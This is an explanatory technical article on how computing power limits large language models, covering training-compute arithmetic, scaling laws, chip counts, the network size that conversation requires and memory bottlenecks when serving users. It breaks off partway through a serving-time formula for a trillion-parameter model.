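# Computing power as a limit on large language models: hardware, training scale and forecasts

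## From network size to computing work

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, both of which take more computing. Data centres do this work on thousands of specialised processors, and the supply of processors, memory and electricity grows at a limited rate. Anyone forecasting progress in AI needs to consider how far that supply holds back larger and more capable models. The first step is to estimate how much calculation a network of a given size needs.

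### The cost of one token

A network's size is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers it contains. The largest of Meta's Llama 3 models has 405 billion parameters. Text enters and leaves a network as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's Llama Team (2024) measured 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English.

Training sets the parameters. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the true next token more likely. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests. The parameters stay fixed, and the model generates its answer one token at a time.

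Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying matrices. To process a token, the network multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum. Those are two floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, so a network with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. The 405-billion-parameter Llama needs about 810 billion FLOP per token, or about 400 trillion for a 500-token answer.

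A training token costs three times as much. After the forward pass just described comes a backward pass, which works out how the error depends on each part of the network. It needs two products where the forward pass needed one. The first gives the effect of each parameter on the error, and the second gives the effect of each layer's input, which the algorithm must have before it can move back to the preceding layer. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) count the operations for a single parameter in this way in a university lecture. Two FLOP forward and four backward make six, so a network with N parameters that trains on D tokens needs a total of

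C = 6ND

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Most published estimates of it still use a rule that goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

The 2N rule is an approximation that leaves out attention, the operation through which a token draws on earlier tokens. The work attention requires grows with the length of the text as well as with the size of the network. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because they worked mostly with passages of 1,024 tokens. For the largest Llama 3 (126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide), their fuller formula adds about 4% to the work at the 8,192-token passages of its main training stage. At a context of 128,000 tokens it adds about two-thirds, so the 2N rule gives a good estimate for short exchanges but one that is much too low for very long ones.

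### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its training compute. The loss measures prediction error, and it is high when the model gave little probability to the tokens that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls along smooth power laws. If data is plentiful, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. If the developer divides the compute budget as well as possible between model size and data, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and each further 11% reduction requires another tenfold increase.

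With a fixed computing budget C, developers must choose between a larger network and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured the larger network. In their fit, the best network size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each trained on only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

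Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split by three methods: following the lowest loss across whole training runs, comparing different sizes at the same compute, and fitting a formula to all the results. All three showed that size and data should grow in nearly equal proportion, with exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for size and 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54 for data.

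Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction with a model named Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This is a single comparison at large scale, as they acknowledge, but the smaller model also did better on nearly every other measure.

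The earlier study went wrong partly because of the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that the algorithm makes, which normally shrinks towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run, whatever its length, so a loss that they read off partway through was higher than a run planned to stop at that point would have reached. This made short training look worse than it was. Many of their networks were also very small, under 100 million parameters, and the best size does not follow a perfectly straight trend. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues also left the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers, out of their parameter counts. The table hardly matters in a large network, but in one of their smallest, with two layers of width 128, it held about 6.4 million parameters, against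 0.4 million in the rest of the network.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted shows where a best ratio comes from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a network that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data. With 6ND fixed, shrinking one penalty enlarges the other. If α and β are equal, the loss is lowest where the two penalties are equal, so the best D/N is (B/A)^(1/α) at any compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives an α of about 0.35 and a B about 2.85 times A, which yields the familiar figure of 20 tokens per parameter.

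The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the finding that size and data should grow equally. If B/A is a fifth higher, the best ratio rises from 20 to about 34. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites other teams that confirmed the roughly equal growth, one of which found that better data lowers the best ratio. Meta's experiments suggested a higher ratio. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Llama Team predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. This prediction deserves some caution because it extends a trend fitted on runs at least 3,800 times smaller, and the team's published coefficients, which are rounded, give only about 10.5 trillion tokens at that budget.

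A developer does not need the exact ratio. The Llama Team found that the curve of loss against model size flattens around its minimum as computing budgets grow, so missing the best ratio by a moderate amount raises the loss only slightly.

### Ten times the size, a hundred times the work

Put 20N in place of D and the training rule becomes

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Training compute grows with the square of network size, because a network ten times larger does ten times the work on each token and needs ten times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a network of 1 billion parameters and 1.23 × 10²² FLOP for one of 10 billion, about a hundred times as much. Their largest projection, for a network of 10 trillion parameters, is 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 216 trillion tokens, about 14 times as many tokens as the largest Llama 3 was trained on.

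Under the older law of Kaplan and colleagues, a network ten times larger would have needed only about 23 times the compute. Forecasts that convert hardware into network size therefore depend heavily on which law they use.

### Where models depart from the rule

Computing work grows with the square of network size when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, but developers can choose a different ratio. Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the work rose roughly in proportion to size. The smallest model has 8 billion parameters. The largest has 51 times as many and took about 53 times the compute.

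For the 8-billion-parameter model, this meant training far past the optimum. Meta put the optimal amount at about 200 billion tokens and reported that the model kept improving up to 15 trillion, 75 times as many. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a network of about 77 billion parameters, probably a better one, but serving each token would have taken nearly ten times as much compute. Training takes 6N operations per token and inference takes 2N, so a model uses more compute in service than in training once it has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a popular model, a smaller network trained on more tokens therefore uses less compute over its lifetime.

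Developers train some models on far more data than would be optimal for the compute used. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-1.7B on 36 trillion tokens, about 21,000 per parameter. The same compute would have been optimal for a network more than 30 times larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing and capability in AI, reports in *Open-weight models* that the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models whose parameters anyone can download.

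The word "active" in that figure reflects the other large departure, the mixture-of-experts network. In a dense network such as Llama 3, every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts network replaces some layers with many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, picks eight of 256 experts for each token (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Scale-Up Networking*). The chips must hold all the parameters in memory, but the amount of arithmetic depends on the active ones, so N in both working rules is the number of active parameters.

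Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters in total, about as many as the largest Llama 3, and it trained on slightly more tokens. Its training took only about one twenty-ninth of the compute, because just 13 billion parameters are active for each token. Using the total parameter count in 6ND would overstate the work 31-fold.

The table below shows the training rule applied to model sizes and token counts from Hoffmann and colleagues, the Llama Team, Meta and *UberWeb*.

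| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
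| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The first five models took broadly similar amounts of compute, although the largest is 165 times the size of the smallest. Hoffmann and colleagues counted Gopher's training operations in more detail and got 5.76 × 10²³, about a seventh more than the rule's estimate.

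In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues cited a study in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts networks seemed to shrink at very large sizes, but noted that the study had held training data fixed and might have underrated the method. Developers have continued to build very large mixture-of-experts models. Xu and colleagues list Kimi K2 at 1 trillion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion, and they give Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion. These totals alone are not enough to calculate how much work the training took. For the leading closed models, even the totals are guesses, and the estimates Xu and colleagues cite for GPT-4 range from 0.4 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters.

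### From FLOP to chips

How many chips does a given amount of work require? The largest Llama 3 makes a good example because Meta published the details. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens,

C = 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which matches the figure that Meta reports.

Meta used Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. No real job sustains the peak, because chips spend part of their time moving data and waiting for one another. The share of peak speed that a job achieves is called its utilisation. Meta reports 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384, falling to 38% when it trained on very long passages. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates a higher utilisation, 49%, for the 65-billion-parameter model in the first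 generation of Llama, which Meta trained on 2,048 older chips.

At 40% utilisation, an H100 delivers about 396 trillion FLOP per second. Over 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds, one chip contributes about 2.05 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing the total by this amount gives about 18,500 chips. Xu and colleagues reach the same number and compare it with the roughly 16,000 that Meta used. Meta's reported speed of 400 trillion FLOP per second on each of 16,384 chips implies about 67 days of uninterrupted computing, so the two sets of figures agree well.

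The number is so large because of the deadline. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 100 H100s have enough memory to hold the model and everything that training stores alongside each parameter. Those 100 chips would need some 30 years to finish training.

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 13 times as much work, would need about 244,000 H100s for 60 days under the same assumptions. At 20 tokens per parameter, that budget suits a dense network of about 2 trillion parameters. Newer chips reduce the number needed. The next table lists peak speeds that Xu and colleagues collected.

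| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second, 16-bit) | Chips for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Chips for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 23,400 | 309,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 18,500 | 244,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 8,100 | 107,000 |
| Google TPU7x | 2,307 | 7,900 | 105,000 |

Analysts add up mixed fleets in H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its peak speed relative to the H100. A B200 counts as about 2.3. The unit leaves out memory, networking and any differences in utilisation between chips. Utilisation matters as much as the number of chips. At 30% utilisation instead of 40%, the larger run would need about 325,000 H100s.

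### What "bottleneck" can mean

*MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026), a framework for modelling AI hardware, defines a binding constraint as the one whose removal would speed up the whole system most. This definition identifies the bottleneck but not how to remove it, which is the important part for a forecast. People who describe computing power as a bottleneck on AI may mean any of three situations.

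Beyond some number, adding chips no longer shortens a training run, however much money is available. The limit is physical, because the chips have to exchange results every time the algorithm updates the parameters, and signals take time to travel. Using twice as many chips would in theory have halved Meta's training time, but may not have done so in practice. A different chip, network or training method might shorten a run that has reached this limit.

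In a shortage, suitable hardware exists, but suppliers cannot deliver as much as buyers want at current prices. A rich developer can outbid the others, but this does not increase the total supply of chips. New factories and power stations relieve the shortage after some delay. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, the computing power sold per quarter takes two and a half years to grow tenfold. A shortage therefore affects when a larger training run happens and who can do it first.

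The remaining possibility is that a company chooses to use its compute elsewhere. A company with 244,000 H100s may prefer to serve customers, run experiments or train a small network for a very long time. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model is small because Meta wanted it to be cheap to run, so its size doesn't show how large a network Meta's hardware could have trained. A company can reverse this choice as soon as its priorities change.

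A chip shortage, a choice by developers and a physical limit can look the same from outside, since in each case the largest networks stop growing. If developers are bidding up the rent on chips, a shortage is likely. If chips are easy to rent and nobody attempts a larger run, the cause is more likely a choice or a physical limit. A physical limit shows up in engineering data as falling utilisation on larger clusters.

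## How large a network conversation requires

Ratings that people have given to chatbots since 2015 suggest that a few minutes of sensible conversation requires only a fairly small network, even though chatbots became fluent in the same years that language models became very large. Knowledge and careful reasoning require a larger network, but most tests of conversation barely measure them.

### Turing's estimate

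The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated how much storage a computer would need to hold a convincing conversation. In his imitation game, now known as the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer with a storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions.

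That is 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer Turing was using. Estimates of the brain's capacity at the time ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing leaned towards the lower estimates and thought that the brain used most of its capacity to retain visual impressions, which a machine conversing by text would not need. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ binary digits.

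Turing did not expect speed to be a problem, because parts of existing machines worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The main difficulty was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to fill the store, provided they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a simple program that could learn, then teaching it much as one teaches a child.

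Developers eventually built machines that converse by training them, but these machines need far more speed than Turing allowed for. Nerve cells work at the same time, whereas a computer of 1950 carried out its instructions one after another. Google's chatbot Meena, a small network by today's standards, needs about 5 billion operations for each token. At a million operations per second, faster than any computer of 1950, one token would take nearly an hour and a half.

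### From film subtitles to LaMDA

Most early chatbots relied on handwritten rules. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a network on 923 million tokens of film subtitles to predict each line from the one before. They gave no parameter count, but a standard network with their layout (two layers of 4,096 memory cells and a vocabulary of 100,000 words) would have at least 400 million. Four judges compared its answers to 200 questions with those of Cleverbot, a popular chatbot. At least three of the four preferred the network on 97 questions and Cleverbot on 60.

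The network's answers were short and inconsistent. It answered that it was a lawyer when asked for its job and a doctor when asked what it did. It also answered that spiders had three legs. Vinyals and Le attributed the inconsistency to the simplicity of their model and data. They also questioned the training objective, because predicting the next line leaves out most of what people are trying to achieve when they talk. They thought realistic conversation might require substantial changes to the model, and did not suggest that a larger version would be enough.

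In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google tested whether a network could converse well if it just had more parameters and more training text, or whether it also needed hand-built components. Their chatbot, Meena, had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

Crowd workers held 100 conversations with each version they tested, on any subject, for 14 to 28 turns. They judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what had come before. Specificity matters because a program that replied only "I don't know" or "ok" scored 70% for making sense on a fixed set of prompts. The overall score is the average of the two percentages. People scored 86%, Meena 79%, the older chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot 56% each, and DialoGPT, a network of 762 million parameters, 48%.

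Across different versions of Meena, the score rose almost in a straight line as prediction error fell. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that better prediction might bring the human score within reach, although they could not tell whether the trend would continue. Larger networks with more data predict better, so this result supports scaling up. But Meena's score also depended on how its replies were chosen. The network alone scored 72%. Limiting each choice to the 40 likeliest tokens raised the score to 74%, and adding a rule that threw out repetitive replies raised it to 79%. Without that rule, about a third of conversations had become repetitive towards the end.

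Meena was small, but training it took a lot of computation. Google used 2,048 processor cores for 30 days and went through the training text 164 times. By the 6ND rule, this took at most 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half as much as training GPT-3, which is 67 times larger.

OpenAI released its GPT-3 results a few months after the Meena results. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) argued for scale because it made a network more versatile. Their network of 175 billion parameters could attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Human readers had difficulty telling its news articles from real ones. It still did poorly on some tasks, and writing a convincing article is a different skill from keeping up a conversation. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, whether or not the continuation was a useful answer.

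Google's next chatbot, LaMDA, allowed a more direct comparison of the effects of size and tuning, which is further training after the main run. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) trained networks of 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters on a dataset of 1.56 trillion words. They then tuned the networks on dialogues that crowd workers had rated, including 6,400 collected to improve quality. Raters also judged the models' replies to 1,477 short dialogues. Larger networks gave more sensible, specific and interesting replies both with and without tuning, but size alone did little to make replies safer.

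After tuning, the largest LaMDA gave sensible replies 92.3% of the time. Thoppilan and colleagues thought that an untuned network might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to do as well. Even a network a hundred times larger would have almost 14 trillion parameters and need about ten thousand times the training compute, because compute grows with the square of network size. The estimate is a loose extrapolation from three network sizes, but it shows why developers turned to tuning.

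### A small tuned model against GPT-3

The best-known evidence that conversation doesn't need a large network comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tuned versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and called the results InstructGPT. Forty contractors supplied examples of good answers for the networks to copy, then ranked alternative answers. A separate model learned to predict these rankings, and each network was trained further to produce answers that this model scored highly.

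Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 135 times as many parameters, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it. The two networks share the same basic design, so the difference comes from tuning. In a preliminary check, raters who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT models over GPT-3 about as often as those who had, so the result does not merely reflect the tastes of the raters who supplied that data.

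The result is limited evidence about conversation. Only 8.4% of the prompts in OpenAI's dataset were chat, while nearly half asked for a piece of writing such as a story. The untuned GPT-3 was also easy to beat, because it often failed to follow the instruction at all. The InstructGPT models still made up facts, hedged at length over simple questions and accepted false premises. Still, the comparison shows that a network of about a billion parameters can give answers that people find more useful than those of a much larger untuned one.

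### The 2025 Turing test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a three-party version of the imitation game with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators judged each system to be the human over 1,023 games.

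| System | All games | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. With the persona prompt, interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than that. Turing set a lower standard, under which interrogators are right no more than 70% of the time, so the machine needs to win only 30% of games. Llama and GPT-4.5 met this standard overall even with the basic prompt, although both fell just short among the undergraduates.

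The persona prompt told the model to behave like a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang, knows little about the world and mostly replies in fewer than five words. It doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing any of the model's parameters. Jones and Bergen saw no reason to credit the prompt rather than the model, since developers could train the same behaviour into it. Even so, a network's size is a poor guide to its score without instructions on how to behave, as GPT-4o with the basic prompt did no better than ELIZA.

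The experiment shows that 405 billion parameters are enough to pass, but not how many are necessary, because the final test included no small language model and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5. The judging may even have suited small models. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Among the reasons they gave for their verdicts, a witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable signs of a human, and a small network would give fewer suspiciously good answers.

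### Models that fit on a phone

Turing measured machines by their storage, and networks can be measured the same way. At 16 bits per parameter, the systems above compare with his estimate as follows.

| System | Parameters | Storage | Multiple of Turing's estimate | Evidence on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyals and Le's network | at least 0.4 billion | at least 0.8 GB | at least 6 | Preferred to Cleverbot on 97 questions, against 60 |
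| Smallest InstructGPT | 1.3 billion | 2.6 GB | 21 | Preferred to GPT-3, mostly on tasks other than chat |
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 5.2 GB | 42 | 79%, against 86% for people |
| Largest LaMDA | 137 billion | 274 GB | 2,200 | 92.3% of replies sensible after tuning |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 6,500 | Taken for the human in 56% of games with persona |

Phones commonly have 8 gigabytes of memory or more, and developers can store each parameter in 4 bits with some loss of accuracy. Meena would then take up 1.3 gigabytes, and the smallest InstructGPT model would take up 0.65 gigabytes, about five times Turing's estimate. Neither model took a Turing test, so his estimate may be further off than this suggests, but it looks much closer than a comparison with Llama would imply.

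The ratings of Meena and InstructGPT probably understate what a phone-sized model can do now, because developers have since trained networks of this size on far more text. Alibaba trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 590 times as many tokens as Meena's dataset contained, and the model would need less than a gigabyte at 4 bits per parameter.

### Knowledge, memory and reasoning

If a few billion parameters are enough for fluent conversation, a chip shortage would do little to stop developers from building chatbots capable of it. The shortage would matter more for abilities that short conversations rarely test. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged that their fixed test set contained no basic arithmetic or harder factual questions, and that even their longer conversations may have been too short to test long-term memory.

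Larger versions of LaMDA more often made factual claims that reliable sources supported, perhaps because they had room to memorise more uncommon facts. When a fluent network lacks a fact, it produces a plausible but made-up one. In one conversation, LaMDA's first draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active until the late 1960s, but her first solo exhibition was in the early 1970s.

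But a network can also look facts up. Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA to send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator before it replied. In the Gascoigne conversation, it searched, dropped the false claim and mentioned her training in Japanese flower arrangement instead. With these tools, sources supported 73.2% of the replies in which LaMDA made claims about the world. Crowd workers with the same kind of access still did much better, so search reduces but does not remove the need for a large network. Search also helps with facts that change, such as someone's age, which a larger network would still get wrong once its training data was out of date.

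A network's ability to remember a long conversation depends more on how much text it can take in at once than on its number of parameters. Meena used at most seven earlier turns, so it had no access to anything the user had said before them. A developer can train a small network to accept a longer conversation, but each reply then requires more computation and more of the chip's memory. The Turing test provides almost no evidence about long memory, because the median game lasted only eight messages.

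Size made the most difference on tasks that require exact work. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports how often language models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. The InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, the one with about 6.7 billion 5.4%, and the one with 175 billion 35.6%. Tuning did not help at the largest size, where the untuned GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time.

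This is one narrow task from 2022, and better training has probably lowered the model size it requires. Still, it shows that a preference test can be a misleading guide to reliability. Raters liked the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but a model of about that size almost never completed a simple edit correctly. Larger models did much better, though even the largest failed more than 60% of the time.

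## Serving users: limits of memory and speed

A chip that serves users often spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. The largest Llama 3 takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it needs at least eleven H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. By the rule of 2N FLOP per token, eleven H100s at peak speed could do the arithmetic for about 13,400 tokens per second. With a single user they produce at most 45, because every parameter must be read from memory again for each token.

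### Arithmetic intensity

A processor can store only a small amount of data on the chip itself. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor, holds a large model's parameters, and the processor reads them each time the network runs. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read this data. Janapa Reddi gives it as 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100.

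Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP that a job performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. It puts a ceiling on the speed of the job:

speed ≤ the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The two terms are equal at the chip's balance point. For the H100 this is

989 trillion FLOP per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 295 FLOP per byte

On an H100, a job that does fewer than 295 FLOP per byte read from memory is memory-bound, and faster arithmetic would not speed it up. A job with a higher intensity is compute-bound. Writing text for one user is an extreme case of a memory-bound job. Each 16-bit parameter occupies 2 bytes and is used in 2 FLOP, so the intensity is 1 FLOP per byte and the H100 runs at 1/295 of its peak. That limits it to 45 tokens per second, when its arithmetic speed would allow 13,400.

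Newer chips have kept roughly the same balance. Nvidia's B200 reads 8 terabytes per second, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a catalogue from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips. With a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, its balance point is 281. The H200, which pairs the H100's processor with faster memory, has a lower balance point of about 206. When parameters are stored in 4 bits, the B200's memory delivers four times as many parameters per second and the chip does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

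Moving data also takes far more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, report that fetching 64 bits from separate memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. Those figures come from an older generation of chips, but they help explain why designers cannot simply add bandwidth.

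### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages that use the hardware very differently. The first, prefill, processes the whole prompt at once. Each parameter read from memory is used for every token of the prompt, so an 8,000-token prompt has an intensity of around 8,000 FLOP per byte at 16 bits, far above the balance point. The second stage, decode, produces the answer by running the network once per token, because each new token depends on the one before.

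Janapa Reddi uses a simple formula for each stage. Prefill time is the computation the prompt requires, 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, divided by the speed the chip achieves. Each decode step takes as long as reading the parameters from memory once. If a single H100 runs the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for one user, it processes an 8,000-token prompt in about 0.3 seconds at 40% utilisation. Reading the 16 gigabytes of parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds, so a 1,000-token answer takes 4.8 seconds, about 15 times as long as the prompt, although the prompt has eight times as many tokens.

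The main remedy is batching, which runs many users' requests through the network together. One read of the parameters then produces a token for each user, and the intensity at 16 bits roughly equals the number of users. If parameters were the only data to move, an H100 would reach its balance point with about 295 users. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, estimates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* that serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times as much as serving them in large batches.

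### The KV cache

The system has to move data about the conversation so far as well as the parameters. In each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies the new token's query by each earlier token's key to get a weight for that earlier token, then adds up the earlier tokens' values in proportion to their weights. The earlier keys and values do not change, so the system stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

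Patel and Singh calculate its size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The first 2 is for keys and values, and the last 2 is the number of bytes in a 16-bit number. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. The smallest Llama 3 has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, with 128 numbers each, so every token adds 131 kilobytes to the cache, although its text is only about four bytes. The table shows Patel and Singh's figures for one conversation.

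| Model | Key-value heads per layer | Parameters (GB) | Cache at 4,096 tokens (GB) | Cache at 131,072 tokens (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 96 | 350 | 19.3 | 618 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 13.4 | 2.1 | 68.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8 | 140 | 1.3 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 16 | 0.54 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 1 | 5 | 0.08 | 2.4 |

The last column is partly hypothetical because several of these models cannot accept a text that long. It still shows that one long conversation can take up more memory than the model itself.

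Each user has a separate cache, and the chip has to read all of them at every step, so batching does not reduce the amount of cache read per user. The caches also take up memory. An H100 that holds the smallest Llama 3 has 64 gigabytes left, enough for 119 conversations of 4,096 tokens or three of 131,072. Both numbers are below the 295 users needed to fully use the chip's arithmetic capacity. Reading all 80 gigabytes of memory takes 24 milliseconds, so when the memory is full, each user receives at most about 42 tokens per second.

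Developers have therefore redesigned attention to shrink the cache. In the original design, every head has its own keys and values. Multi-query attention, which Gemma 2B uses, gives all heads in a layer one shared set, which somewhat reduces quality. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which several heads share a set, and Patel and Singh report that it keeps most of the quality. Llama 2 70B uses this method and therefore needs a smaller cache than the 7B model, despite being ten times as large.

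Multi-head latent attention, introduced by DeepSeek, compresses keys and values into one short list of numbers per token. Patel and Singh estimate that this cuts the memory they need by about a factor of ten compared with the original design, with no loss of quality. The method requires extra arithmetic, which is worthwhile when the chip's arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

Long sessions with AI agents, which call tools and work through many steps, can still fill the memory. Each step mostly repeats the previous step's text and adds a little, so operators keep the cache between steps. SemiAnalysis describes systems that move the cache to ordinary memory or solid-state drives until the next step, and that send each conversation back to the machines that already hold its cache.

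### A trillion-parameter model on one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) combines these factors in an example of a large modern system. The model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. It runs across a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which together have 13.4 terabytes of HBM, a bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second and a peak speed of 720,000 trillion FLOP per second in 4-bit arithmetic.

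At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. Each token uses only 32 billion of them, but the tokens in a large batch go to different experts, so the rack has to read nearly all the parameters at each step, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. Kimi uses latent attention and stores its cache in 8 bits, which reduces the cache to about 35 kilobytes per token, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's. For a user with an 8,000-token prompt, the rack reads about 280 megabytes of cache per step, which takes about half a microsecond.

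Now suppose that every user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. Over the whole answer, moving data takes 869 milliseconds plus about 0.5 milliseconds for each user. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user, most of it spent on the prompt. Operators can overlap the two by slipping pieces of new prompts into the decode steps of other users, a technique called chunked prefill, so that the prompts use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. The time for U users is then the larger of the two totals:

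time = max(869 + 0.5U, 1.5U) milliseconds

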